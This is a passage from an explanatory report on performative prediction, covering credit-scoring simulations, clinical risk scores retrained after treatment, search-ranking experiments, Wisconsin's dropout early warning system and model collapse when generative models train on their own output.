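ε × (actual chance of repayment − 0.5) × predicted chance of repayment

At ε = 50, an applicant with an actual repayment chance of 80% and a predicted chance of 90% gains 13.5 points, while one with an actual chance of 30% and a predicted chance of 20% loses 2 points. The new score then determines the new chance of repayment. The training objective also includes a penalty for differences between the average scores of Black and white applicants.

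Retraining only on accepted applicants ended further from the stable model than retraining on complete data did. Adding data from the two previous rounds, as Khorsandi and colleagues' method does, made almost no difference, because the older datasets also lacked outcomes for rejected applicants. Retraining with a standard statistical correction for missing outcomes diverged. The correction assumes that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance, which isn't true when the lender uses a fixed cut-off.

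Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that gives each rejected applicant a range of possible repayment rates, based on the most similar applicants the lender has accepted in any round, and trains against roughly the worst case in that range. By the end, the average range was 16% to 24%, and the method's performative risk closely matched that of retraining on complete data. The loss from deploying each new model also became very small at all three strengths tested (ε = 50, 90 and 150, with ten runs at each).

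The ranges depend on a limit on how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants, and a lender cannot learn this limit from accepted applicants alone. Valdrighi and colleagues assumed in their main experiment that the lender knew it. When they estimated it from 2,000 applicants accepted at random, the estimate was nearly twice the true value, but using it raised the performative risk by only 0.001.

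Throughout, they used the stable model that retraining reaches with complete data as their benchmark. They did not compare this model with the performative optimum, so the experiment shows how to recover from missing outcomes but not how much anticipatory training could improve results.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these five studies runs all three training methods across a range of strengths.

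| Study | What responds | Strengths tested | One-off training | Retraining | Anticipatory training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdomo and colleagues | Features of all applicants | Several, from ε = 0.01 | As the starting point | Yes | Optimum marked in the two-feature version |
| Miller and colleagues | Features of all applicants; outcomes in the regression | One weak, one strong | No | Stochastic versions | Yes |
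| Kirev and colleagues | Outcomes | Full range of a | Yes | Two separate settings | Yes |
| Cyffers and colleagues | Features of one group | Several | No | In full on synthetic data; gradient steps on house prices | Yes |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | Credit scores, then repayment | ε = 50, 90 and 150 | No | Yes | No |

Kirev and colleagues come closest, but their two retraining runs use response rules outside the range they used to compare the other methods. The hand calculation for their credit rule suggests that a finer grid could reveal effects that a few values miss. Testing only a = 0.9 and a = 0.25 would have made retraining look reliable, while testing only a = 0.75 would have made it look harmful.

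### What invented responses cannot show

Credit records do not measure how strongly applicants would respond to a new model, so they cannot be used to determine which value of ε is realistic. Some of the large values are physically impossible. At ε = 80, a weight of 0.1 on open credit lines would require an applicant to change their number of lines by 8 standard deviations, which for most people would mean having a negative number. Retraining failures at such values may not apply to an actual lender.

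The designer of a simulation also chooses how applicants respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues assume that applicants change their features without changing their chance of default, while Kirev and colleagues assume the reverse. Real applicants might change both, for example by paying off a debt to raise their score and becoming safer borrowers as a result. Different assumptions about the response can lead to opposite conclusions about retraining, even with the same records.

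The simulations also favour anticipatory training, because the simulated response matches its assumptions. The credit simulator shifts features exactly as the two-stage method assumes. Kirev and colleagues give their method the true constants. Cyffers and colleagues found that estimating the strength of the shift worked almost as well as knowing it, but their estimate still assumed the correct form. These experiments therefore test whether the methods work when the developer understands the response, but a lender's main difficulty may be that it doesn't understand the response.

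Like the distribution map, the simulations leave out delayed responses and outside changes. Kirev and colleagues suggest that future work use shifts measured in randomised experiments on real systems.

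## Clinical risk scores retrained on patients they helped to treat

Hospitals use risk scores to decide whom to treat, so the scores change the outcomes they predict. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of a serious complication without treatment. Doctors treat patients whose score is above 30%, and treatment halves the risk. The first score, trained on records from before anyone used it, is 40%. Doctors treat the group, and the complication rate falls to 20%. Retraining on those outcomes gives a score of 20%, so doctors stop treating the group and the rate returns to 40%. With each further retraining, the score alternates between 40% and 20%, like the forecasts in the earlier school example.

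Both scores' predictions of the complication rate are off by 20 percentage points. But 200 of every 1,000 patients have the complication when the first score guides treatment, compared with 400 when the retrained one does.

If doctors increase treatment gradually as the score rises, repeated retraining can settle on a score that leads to too little treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If a score of 30% leads doctors to give half the full treatment, the patient's risk is 30%, so retraining gives the same score again. If treatment is proportional to the score, the original score of 50% would have led to five sixths of the full treatment and a risk of about 17%. The patient's risk is therefore nearly twice as high under the stable score, even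 though that score is accurate.

### Why measured accuracy can mislead

Doctors deciding whether to treat a patient need to know the patient's risk without treatment. Once they act on a risk score, the records of the patients they treat show outcomes after treatment instead. A more effective treatment prevents more of the predicted outcomes, which makes a correct score look less accurate.

A common measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the complication scored higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If a second group of the same size has a 10% risk and receives no treatment, the AUC is 0.70 before deployment. It falls to 0.60 when treatment halves the first group's risk to 20%, and it would fall to 0.50 if treatment lowered that risk to 10%. The score has not changed, and it still identifies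 the patients who need treatment.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect with a published hospital model. They added treatments after some of its alerts and then removed some of the complications. The model's measured AUC fell as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model stayed the same. They warn that a hospital might respond by updating or abandoning a model that works.

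*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses models that stay accurate after deployment but harm patients. It also finds that a drop in discrimination (the ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients) can be a sign of benefit.

Minimising performative risk does not solve this problem. Suppose the untreated risk is 90%, doctors treat patients with scores above 50%, and treatment halves the risk. A score of 90% leads to a complication rate of 45% and an average squared loss of 0.45. A score of 45% leaves patients untreated, so 90% have the complication, and the loss is 0.29. Both scores miss the resulting complication rate by 45 points, but the second has a lower loss because the outcomes of untreated patients are easier to predict. The hospital would therefore have to add a penalty for complications, as in the earlier drug example.

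### Retraining after successful treatment

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses retraining when higher scores lead to more treatment and treatment lowers risk. Each type of patient then has exactly one score that retraining would leave unchanged. Retraining fails to reach it if, near that score, an extra point of score lowers the actual risk by a point or more. The scores then end up swinging between two values. An extra point lowers the risk by more when treatment is more effective or clinicians follow the score more closely. In the example with a 50% untreated risk, each point of score lowers the risk by two thirds of a point, so the score moves from 50% to 17%, 39% and 24% as it converges on 30%.

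They also simulated a hospital that replaces a crude score with a better one. The crude score, trained on 100 patients, sorts people into two risk levels. The new one is a logistic regression, which has the right form for the simulated data. Without interventions, the crude score's risk estimates are off by 12.4 percentage points on average, and the regression's by 5.6. But when doctors had already used the crude score to shift care from low-risk to high-risk patients, the regression trained on the resulting outcomes misestimated the risk without intervention by 21.5 points, so leaving the crude score in place would have been better. The simulation tests only one strength of response and assumes that every doctor follows the score.

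*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) varied the strength of feedback in a much larger simulation, using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The simulation set that strength through the effective intervention rate, the share of correctly predicted bad outcomes that staff prevent. If doctors act on half of the correct alerts and save 10% of those patients, the rate is 5%. It is also 5% if they act on a twentieth of the correct alerts and treatment always works, so the retraining results do not separate adherence from effectiveness.

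The researchers divided the records into ten periods. They trained a model on one period, changed some of the deaths it predicted in the next period to survivals, retrained it, and repeated the process. After each update, they set the alert threshold to catch 90% of deaths. After a single retraining, the mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it correctly raises no alert.

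An earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), gives more detail for the Boston patients:

| Effective intervention rate | Average specificity over all retrainings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.41 |

Making the feedback ten times as strong less than doubled the damage. One reason may be that the simulation also included neglect. It assumed that 1% of the patients correctly predicted to survive would die because staff paid them less attention. If 1,000 of 10,000 patients would die without intervention, and the model raises no alert for half of the other 9,000, then a 5% intervention rate prevents 45 deaths and neglect causes 45. Some of the damage at the lowest rate may therefore come from neglect rather than successful treatment.

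Vaid and colleagues compared these models with models retrained on outcomes that no prediction had affected, not with a model left unchanged. Their results therefore show that feedback damages retraining, but not that a hospital should stop retraining. They note that a model nobody updates can also get worse as patients and medical practice change.

Even if a score is left unchanged, its use can degrade other scores. In another simulation, the researchers deployed a model that predicted kidney injury and then trained a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. Using the kidney model prevented 18 of these at a 5% intervention rate and 185 at 50%. The new mortality model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower than that of a model trained on unaffected records.

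### When a prediction of death comes true

Clinical predictions can also be self-fulfilling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* contrasts hospital readmission scores, which can prompt care that keeps patients from returning, with mortality scores, which can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the second case with records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom died. When the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors who trust it switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. The next model learns from that death as though it had been unavoidable.

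This study compares retraining with one-off training. One model was trained on the first two years of data and never changed, while others were retrained as each new year's data arrived. Retraining gave a much higher AUC than the unchanged model when there was no feedback, but the unchanged model did better when there was. Doctors who ignore the model produce no feedback, so the advantage must switch at some level of trust between none and full.

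The simulation's strongest feedback is an extreme case in which doctors always follow the model. If the model wrongly predicts death for 20% of the patients who would survive, recorded deaths rise from 10 to 28 in every 100 patients. Vaid and colleagues consider such rigid adherence unrealistic. When Adam and colleagues lowered doctors' trust to between 50% and 90%, false alarms increased more slowly. Lowering trust in response to rising false alarms helped with one type of model but not another.

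False alarms increased fastest when the model learned only from the newest records, and more slowly when it also kept the original ones. Earlier research on the same hospital, which did not include feedback, had favoured retraining on the latest year because the model then adapted fastest to a change in the records system.

AUC can miss this kind of damage. In one test with logistic regression, it stayed roughly constant while the false-alarm rate kept rising, because the model still ranked patients in much the same order. The researchers also scored their models on outcomes unaltered by the feedback, which a hospital would not have. In a follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) point out that a deteriorating model can seem stable or even improving when judged on outcomes it has affected.

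The follow-up also varied the chance that a false prediction of death comes true. In one model, 20% of predictions for survivors were false alarms, and half of these came true. It deteriorated less than a model with a 10% false-alarm rate whose false alarms all came true, though both started with roughly the same number of wrong records. Raising the alert threshold removes only borderline errors, while doctors who reject errors at random also catch some of the model's most confident ones.

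### Responses observed on a hospital ward

All the feedback in these studies is simulated. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) measured how staff responded to CHARTwatch, which has been used since October 2020 to predict which patients will deteriorate on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto.

The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. They tended to take more action after alerts they agreed with. The researchers also simulated retraining with effective intervention rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and judged that 10% was closest to what they had seen on the wards.

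The altered outcomes changed CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, but the changes added up. In the Boston simulation, one retraining at a 5% intervention rate lowered the AUC by 9.5%, from 0.82 to 0.74. The two studies used different patients, models and alert thresholds, so a hospital cannot assume either figure applies to its own score.

The Toronto study observed the response but simulated the retraining. Its 2% figure measures the damage from altered outcomes, not the difference between a retrained model and an unchanged one. If changes in patients or equipment would degrade an unchanged model by more than that, retraining could still be worthwhile.

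### Managing some patients without the score

A hospital can keep learning about untreated risk if it calculates no score for a random hold-out group of patients, treats them as it did before the score existed, and trains each new model only on this group. Untreated patients with scores can't replace the group, because their scores influenced doctors' decisions not to treat them. In the example with a 40% risk, no patient with a score of 40% goes untreated.

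Holding patients out puts them at greater risk. Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 patients a round, all with an untreated risk of 40%, and would treat none of them without a score. Being held out then raises each patient's risk by 20 percentage points. A small held-out group exposes fewer patients to this added risk, but its estimate is more likely to be 30% or less by chance, which would leave everyone untreated in the next round. The table shows the expected number of extra complications per round.

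| Patients held out | Chance of a misleading estimate | Extra complications among held-out patients | Extra complications from misleading estimates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15% | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| 50 | 10% | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| 100 | 2% | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| 200 | 0.2% | 40 | below 1 | 40 |

Ordinary retraining causes 200 extra complications every second round, an average of 100 per round. Leaving the score unchanged causes none, because the untreated risk in this example never changes. The case for a hold-out group therefore depends on whether the underlying risk keeps changing. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that it does, and argue that a hold-out group then generally does better than either ordinary retraining or no updates.

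They prove that the total cost can grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. A hospital system with eight times as many patients would then have four times the total cost, or half the cost per patient.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the hold-out group would get no score at their first scan, and their doctors would prescribe aspirin according to the best practice available without a score. Some women who would have benefited from aspirin would not get it. Ansari and colleagues object that withholding a score becomes harder to justify once it is part of standard care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues had already addressed the general ethical concern about hold-out groups, arguing that the alternatives expose the whole population to inaccurate scores, while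 a hold-out group limits the harm to a few people.

### Recording treatment and estimating untreated risk

Adding treatment to the model's inputs, a seemingly simpler option, can give misleading estimates of the separate risks for treated and untreated patients, because doctors often treat patients who are sicker in ways that the records don't show. Suppose half the group is frail, with an untreated risk of 60%, and the other half has a risk of 20%. Doctors treat only the frail patients, and treatment halves their risk to 30%. A model without data on frailty will estimate a risk of 30% with treatment and 20% without it, which makes treatment look harmful.

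When Vaid and colleagues added an input for whether staff had acted on a prediction, their models relied on it too heavily and performed worse on new patients. Removing treated patients from the training data left fewer examples of the outcome to learn from. It also requires a record of which alerts staff acted on. Without one, the hospital might have to discard every patient who had an alert.

Colacci and colleagues report that removing only patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate may reduce the damage. This removal can also overcorrect. In the original example, 200 of 1,000 treated patients have the complication. Removing the other 800 leaves records in which every patient with a high score has it, so the retrained score would be 100% instead of 40%.

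A causal model instead estimates how many complications treatment prevented. Suppose a score raises alerts for 200 patients with an untreated risk of 40%, and no alerts for 800 patients with a risk of 5%. After the patients with alerts are treated, 40 patients in each group have the complication. The score appears to have identified only 50% of the patients with complications, and only 20% of its alerts appear correct. If other evidence shows that treatment lowers the risk of patients with alerts by 20 percentage points, it prevented 0.2 × 200 = 40 complications. With those added back, the score identified 80 of the 120 patients who would have had the complication without treatment (67%), and 40% of its alerts were correct.

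Ansari and colleagues generalised this correction to also subtract the effect of treatments that doctors gave before the score existed. In their simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones even when the uncorrected ones were badly wrong. The correction applies to yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, and assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts. It is a way to evaluate an existing score, so a hospital that wanted to retrain the score would also need to know how much treatment helps each type of patient.

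Liley and colleagues suggest measuring patients again after treatment and relating outcomes to those later measurements. This approach needs more data and assumes that a blood pressure lowered by a drug carries the same risk as one that was always low.

Both causal methods can fail if doctors respond to something nobody recorded. In the frailty example, a hospital that compared treated with untreated patients would estimate that treatment raises frail patients' risk by 10 points, when it actually lowers it by 30. More records of the same kind would not reveal the error.

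## Measured feedback in search, schools and models trained on their own output

The theorems and simulations take the strength of feedback as given. Researchers have estimated it in web search and in a school early warning system by comparing people who saw different outputs for nearly random reasons. Language models trained on earlier models' text offer a more direct test, because the developer can choose how much of that text to use.

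### Moving a search result down the page

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results. The case depended partly on how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging a page. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured this in *An engine not a camera* (2024) without access to Google's systems. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged results pages at random before users saw them, and recorded which results users clicked. Some pages kept their original order for comparison.

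The extension ran for 85 volunteers between September 2023 and January 2024 and collected 56,971 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google. The researchers analysed 45,625 of these after discarding clicks from each person's first four days and from pages the extension could not read reliably.

| Change to the Google page | Effect on the result that moved down |
|---|---|
| First result moves to second place | Its share of clicks falls from 43% to 24% |
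| First result moves to third place | Its share falls by 27 percentage points |
| Second result moves to third place | It loses 39% of its clicks |
| First result moves to second place, and adverts and shopping boxes appear | It loses 66% of its clicks |

The last row covers only the 3.2% of cases where Google would normally show a shopping box. The volunteers were people the researchers knew or contacted directly, so the exact figures may not apply to everyone. However, the Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom. The experiment measured only immediate clicks, not slower responses such as websites rewriting their pages to rank higher.

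In every arrangement, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. An engine that retrained by putting the most-clicked result first would therefore tend to keep whatever order it started with. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all the orders as close to performatively stable. But the orders were not equally good, because Google's original first result drew more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension put it there. This difference can be detected by swapping results at random, but not from clicks collected under a single order.

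### From clicks to performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it can cause in people's data by choosing among a given set of actions:

P = the maximum over actions f of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) is person u's data under the firm's current action, and z_f(u) is that person's data under action f. For search, u can be a query instead of a person, with z(u) equal to 1 if the user clicks the result that originally ranked first and 0 otherwise. Moving that result down two places lowers its click rate by 0.27, so P is at least 0.27. The true value may be higher because other actions by Google could change clicks more, and because opposite changes in different users' clicks cancel out in the click rate but not in P.

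A firm's power also depends on its reach. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a traffic service with millions of users affects the roads more than a small competitor does. The same model can therefore produce much stronger feedback at one firm than at another.

Performative power does not convert directly into ε, because only ε divides the change in the data by the change in the model's parameters. Suppose an engine ranks results by score, and the gap between the top two scores varies evenly between 0 and 1 across queries. Raising the second result's score by 0.1 would swap the top two in 10% of queries and lower the original first result's click rate by 0.019, or 0.19 per unit of score. If the gaps varied between 0 and 0.1 instead, the same increase would swap the results in every query, and the response would be 1.9 per unit. The browser experiment would measure a drop of 19 percentage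 points in both cases. Calculating ρ would also require the engine's loss function, which outsiders do not know.

Performative power does limit how much anticipatory training can gain. If the loss changes by at most L_z per unit change in the data, Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained on data from any earlier deployment has an excess risk of at most

4L_zP

The limit also applies to one-off training if the firm's possible actions include using no model. Data under any action are within P of the current data, so data under any two actions are within 2P of each other. Training on data from the wrong action can therefore make a model's loss look up to 2L_zP too low or too high. The factor of 4 arises because the trained model can look better than it is while the performative optimum looks worse than it is.

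For yes-or-no outcomes under squared loss, L_z is 1 if people's features stay the same. The theorem would then guarantee an excess risk below 0.01 only if P is below 0.0025, so no permitted model could change more than one outcome in 400. The search experiment cannot provide this guarantee because it gives a lower limit on P, and the theorem requires an upper limit. A high P also does not prove that anticipatory training would help much. The bank's branch forecasts changed default rates by several percentage points, yet retraining still reached the optimum.

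### Early warning scores in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each public middle school pupil's chance of graduating on time. Every year, the state trained new models on the five most recent groups of pupils whose outcomes it knew. It trained the 2020–21 model for eighth-graders (aged about 13) on data from pupils who were in that grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16. The first available scores date from 2013–14, so they could have affected only the last three of those groups.

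The system labelled pupils as low, moderate or high risk, and the state advised schools to help the high-risk group first. If the help worked, a high-risk label would make dropping out less likely. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* with a regression discontinuity design, comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-off for a label. Pupils received the high-risk label if their estimated chance of graduating, plus an error margin of about 3 points, was below 78.5%. Those on either side of the cut-off were otherwise very similar, so a jump in graduation rates there would measure the label's effect.

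| Change in label | Distance from the cut-off | Pupils | Effect on graduation, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high | Up to 0.5 points | 952 | +5.7 | −4 to 15.5 |
| Moderate to high | Up to 1 point | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Moderate to high | Up to 2 points | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Low to moderate | Up to 1 point | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

All four estimates are positive, but their intervals all include zero, so the data are compatible with no benefit as well as with the main estimate of 4.8 points. A benefit of that size would be substantial, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

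The researchers also checked whether the system's scores and labels helped predict graduation once a model already had the pupils' other data. Adding them raised the AUC only from 0.862 to 0.863. This is weak evidence against feedback, because the scores were calculated from much the same data, and only the yearly model updates gave similar pupils different scores.

In a doctoral thesis from earlier in 2023, Perdomo concluded that the scores were "not performative". The later paper says only that it cannot rule out zero effect, which fits the wide intervals better. About two-thirds of districts looked at the scores each year, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what help schools gave in response. A small effect could therefore mean that schools ignored the labels or that their help did not work.

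Even if the main estimate is right, retraining would have little feedback error to correct. A model that ignored the 4.8-point benefit would make graduation forecasts for high-risk pupils that were 4.8 points too low. These pupils make up 11% of the total, so the error would add 0.11 × 0.048² ≈ 0.00025 to the average squared loss, compared with a loss of about 0.052 for models the researchers trained on the same records. If the effect were 11.6 points, the top of the interval, ignoring it would add about 0.0015.

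The system's actual forecasts had much larger errors. Among pupils with an 80% graduation rate, the system gave white pupils scores of about 35% and other pupils about 60%. Feedback of the estimated size could explain only a small part of these gaps, so an operator should not assume that the model's effect on its data is the cause of poor forecasts after deployment.

More accurate scores might not have helped many more pupils to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues selected the 11% of pupils at highest risk in two ways. The group selected using individual data had a 61% graduation rate, compared with 68% for the group selected using only school and district data. Help that raised each pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points would produce the same number of extra graduates in both groups.

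### When decisions follow a cut-off

The cut-off made the effect measurable, but it also violates the assumption of a smooth response. A tiny change in the score of a pupil near the cut-off can cause a much larger change in the outcome, as in the earlier example of doctors who treat patients above a fixed risk, so no finite ε bounds that pupil's response.

The average response across the state can still be small and fairly smooth, because few pupils are near a cut-off. The study covered about 215,000 pupils. Judging by the numbers near each cut-off, lowering every score by one point would move about 944 pupils from a moderate-risk label to a high-risk one, and about 1,373 from low to moderate. At the main estimates, about 75 more pupils would graduate, raising the overall rate by 0.035 points. The response is self-defeating, because lower scores lead to more graduations, and it is less than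 a tenth as strong as the bank's 0.4. Even at the top of both intervals, the response would be just under 0.1.

This estimate applies only when every score changes by the same amount. A new model that moved many pupils across a cut-off could have a much larger effect, so 0.035 cannot be used as ε in the convergence theorems. If schools helped a fixed number of pupils with the lowest scores, lowering all scores equally would have no effect, but changing the pupils' order would.

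Standard models of strategic applicants also predict that responses jump suddenly at a cut-off, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that real responses often look smoother. Stable points in these models can disappear if even a small share of applicants do not respond strategically. Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues proposed adding random variation to people's responses, which makes conclusions about stability more robust.

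### Models trained on their own output

A generative model's training data can include text or images that earlier models produced. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality model collapse, and they usually measure it on human data rather than by performative risk. A model that always produced the same sentence could predict its own output perfectly, so it would have very low performative risk despite being useless.

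Ilia Shumailov and colleagues began the systematic study of model collapse in 2024, with experiments on a language model and simpler generative models. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports that errors first accumulated from one generation of models to the next, and rare events later disappeared from the output.

The same thing happens when a model learns only the average and spread of some numbers. Suppose the first model estimates them from n human observations, and each later model from n outputs of the model before it. Each model inherits the previous error and adds its own sampling error. Estimates of the spread also tend to shrink. With the usual maximum-likelihood formula and n = 100, the expected variance of the output falls to 37% of its original value after 100 generations, so extreme values become rare.

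Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that errors grew when new output replaced earlier data, but not when the developer kept the human data and added the output to it. The table shows why for the example of estimating an average. It gives the variance of the error, relative to the first model's, when the spread is known and each round adds n observations.

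| Retrainings | Latest output only | All human data and output so far | Half latest output, half new human data | All human data so far, with new data each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.55 | 1.33 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 100 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 0.01 |

When the developer keeps all the data, human data make up only 1% of the total after 99 retrainings, but the variance never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64). One-off training keeps the variance at 1, lower than any procedure here that uses model output. The output contains no new information about the human average, so retraining on it only adds noise. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that accumulating model output can produce a worse model than training on human data alone.

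Bertrand and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied retraining on a fixed set of human data mixed with the latest model's output. They proved that retraining is stable near the best model if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < ½

Here λ is the weight on model output relative to human data, L is a smoothness constant and α is the curvature of the objective near the best model. In this formula, ε is the distance between the best model's output and the human data, not sensitivity. If the best model is perfect, ε is zero and λ must be below ½, so model output must make up less than a third of the mixture.

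Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that this condition is enough for stability but not necessary. In the example of the average, each retraining multiplies the previous error by λ/(1 + λ) and adds new sampling error. That factor is below 1 for any λ, so any fixed share of human data keeps the error bounded.

*Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that seems much more pessimistic, showing that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. If 0.1% of a dataset comes from a model whose average is wrong by one standard deviation, the overall average is wrong by 0.001 standard deviations, however large the dataset is. This is also the typical sampling error with a million observations, so collecting far more would bring little benefit, but the model does not get worse with each generation.

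Keeping the old data does not always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it can work for maximum-likelihood training if the models are sufficiently well behaved, but that some models collapse severely even when the old data are kept. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers several models that train on human data and on one another's output. Even if a developer excludes its own model's output from the training data, the model may still pick up errors from other models.

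Retraining on model output is therefore most harmful when each generation is trained only on unfiltered output from the one before. Keeping the human data usually limits the damage, and adding enough new human data can make retraining worthwhile. Selecting which outputs to retrain on can also help, because the selection adds information that the generator did not have. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* describes research that used a reward model to select the outputs, which in effect trained the generator to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The quality of the result is therefore limited by how well the reward model scores outputs.

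### What a field trial would need

None of these studies compares retraining with one-off training in a working system at several strengths of feedback. The search experiment measured users' responses but did not train a ranking model. Wisconsin retrained its models every year, but the evaluation had no group of schools that kept using the original models. The Toronto hospital study only simulated retraining, and Gao and colleagues tested their language-model router only in an experiment.

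Laboratory studies of generative models offer parts of a suitable design. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives two copies of one language model equal amounts of further training, one on its own output and the other on new human text. Comparing them separates the effect of feedback from the effect of extra training. The starting model could serve as the one-off benchmark. *ForTIFAI* (2025) lowers the share of human data from 100% to 15% over six stages. But the number of retrainings rises as the share falls, so comparing stages cannot separate the effect of one from the effect of the other.

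A field trial could randomly assign school districts to an unchanged model, a retrained model or an anticipatory one. Each district would have to act on its own model's scores, because testing an old model on pupils who had received help based on a new model's scores would measure decoupled risk, not performative risk. To vary the strength of the feedback, the trial could fund tutoring for different shares of high-risk pupils. Some districts would also need to work without scores, to show how graduation rates were changing for other reasons.

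The trial would have to record every prediction alongside the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that even these records may not be enough if each prediction is a continuous function of a pupil's features, because the effects of the prediction and the features are then hard to separate. Making small random changes to the scores would help separate them.

Time and sample size would be the main obstacles in schools. With Wisconsin's five-year delay, retraining three times, each time on pupils who had received the previous model's scores, would take about 15 years. Feedback might add only 0.00025 to squared loss. In a test on about 40,000 pupils, the researchers' estimate of that loss had a margin of error of 0.002, eight times as large. Reducing the margin to 0.00025 would take 64 times as many pupils, about 2.6 million for each model, and Wisconsin has only about 65,000 in each grade.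 A search engine would be more practical for a first trial, because its feedback is stronger and it records clicks immediately.
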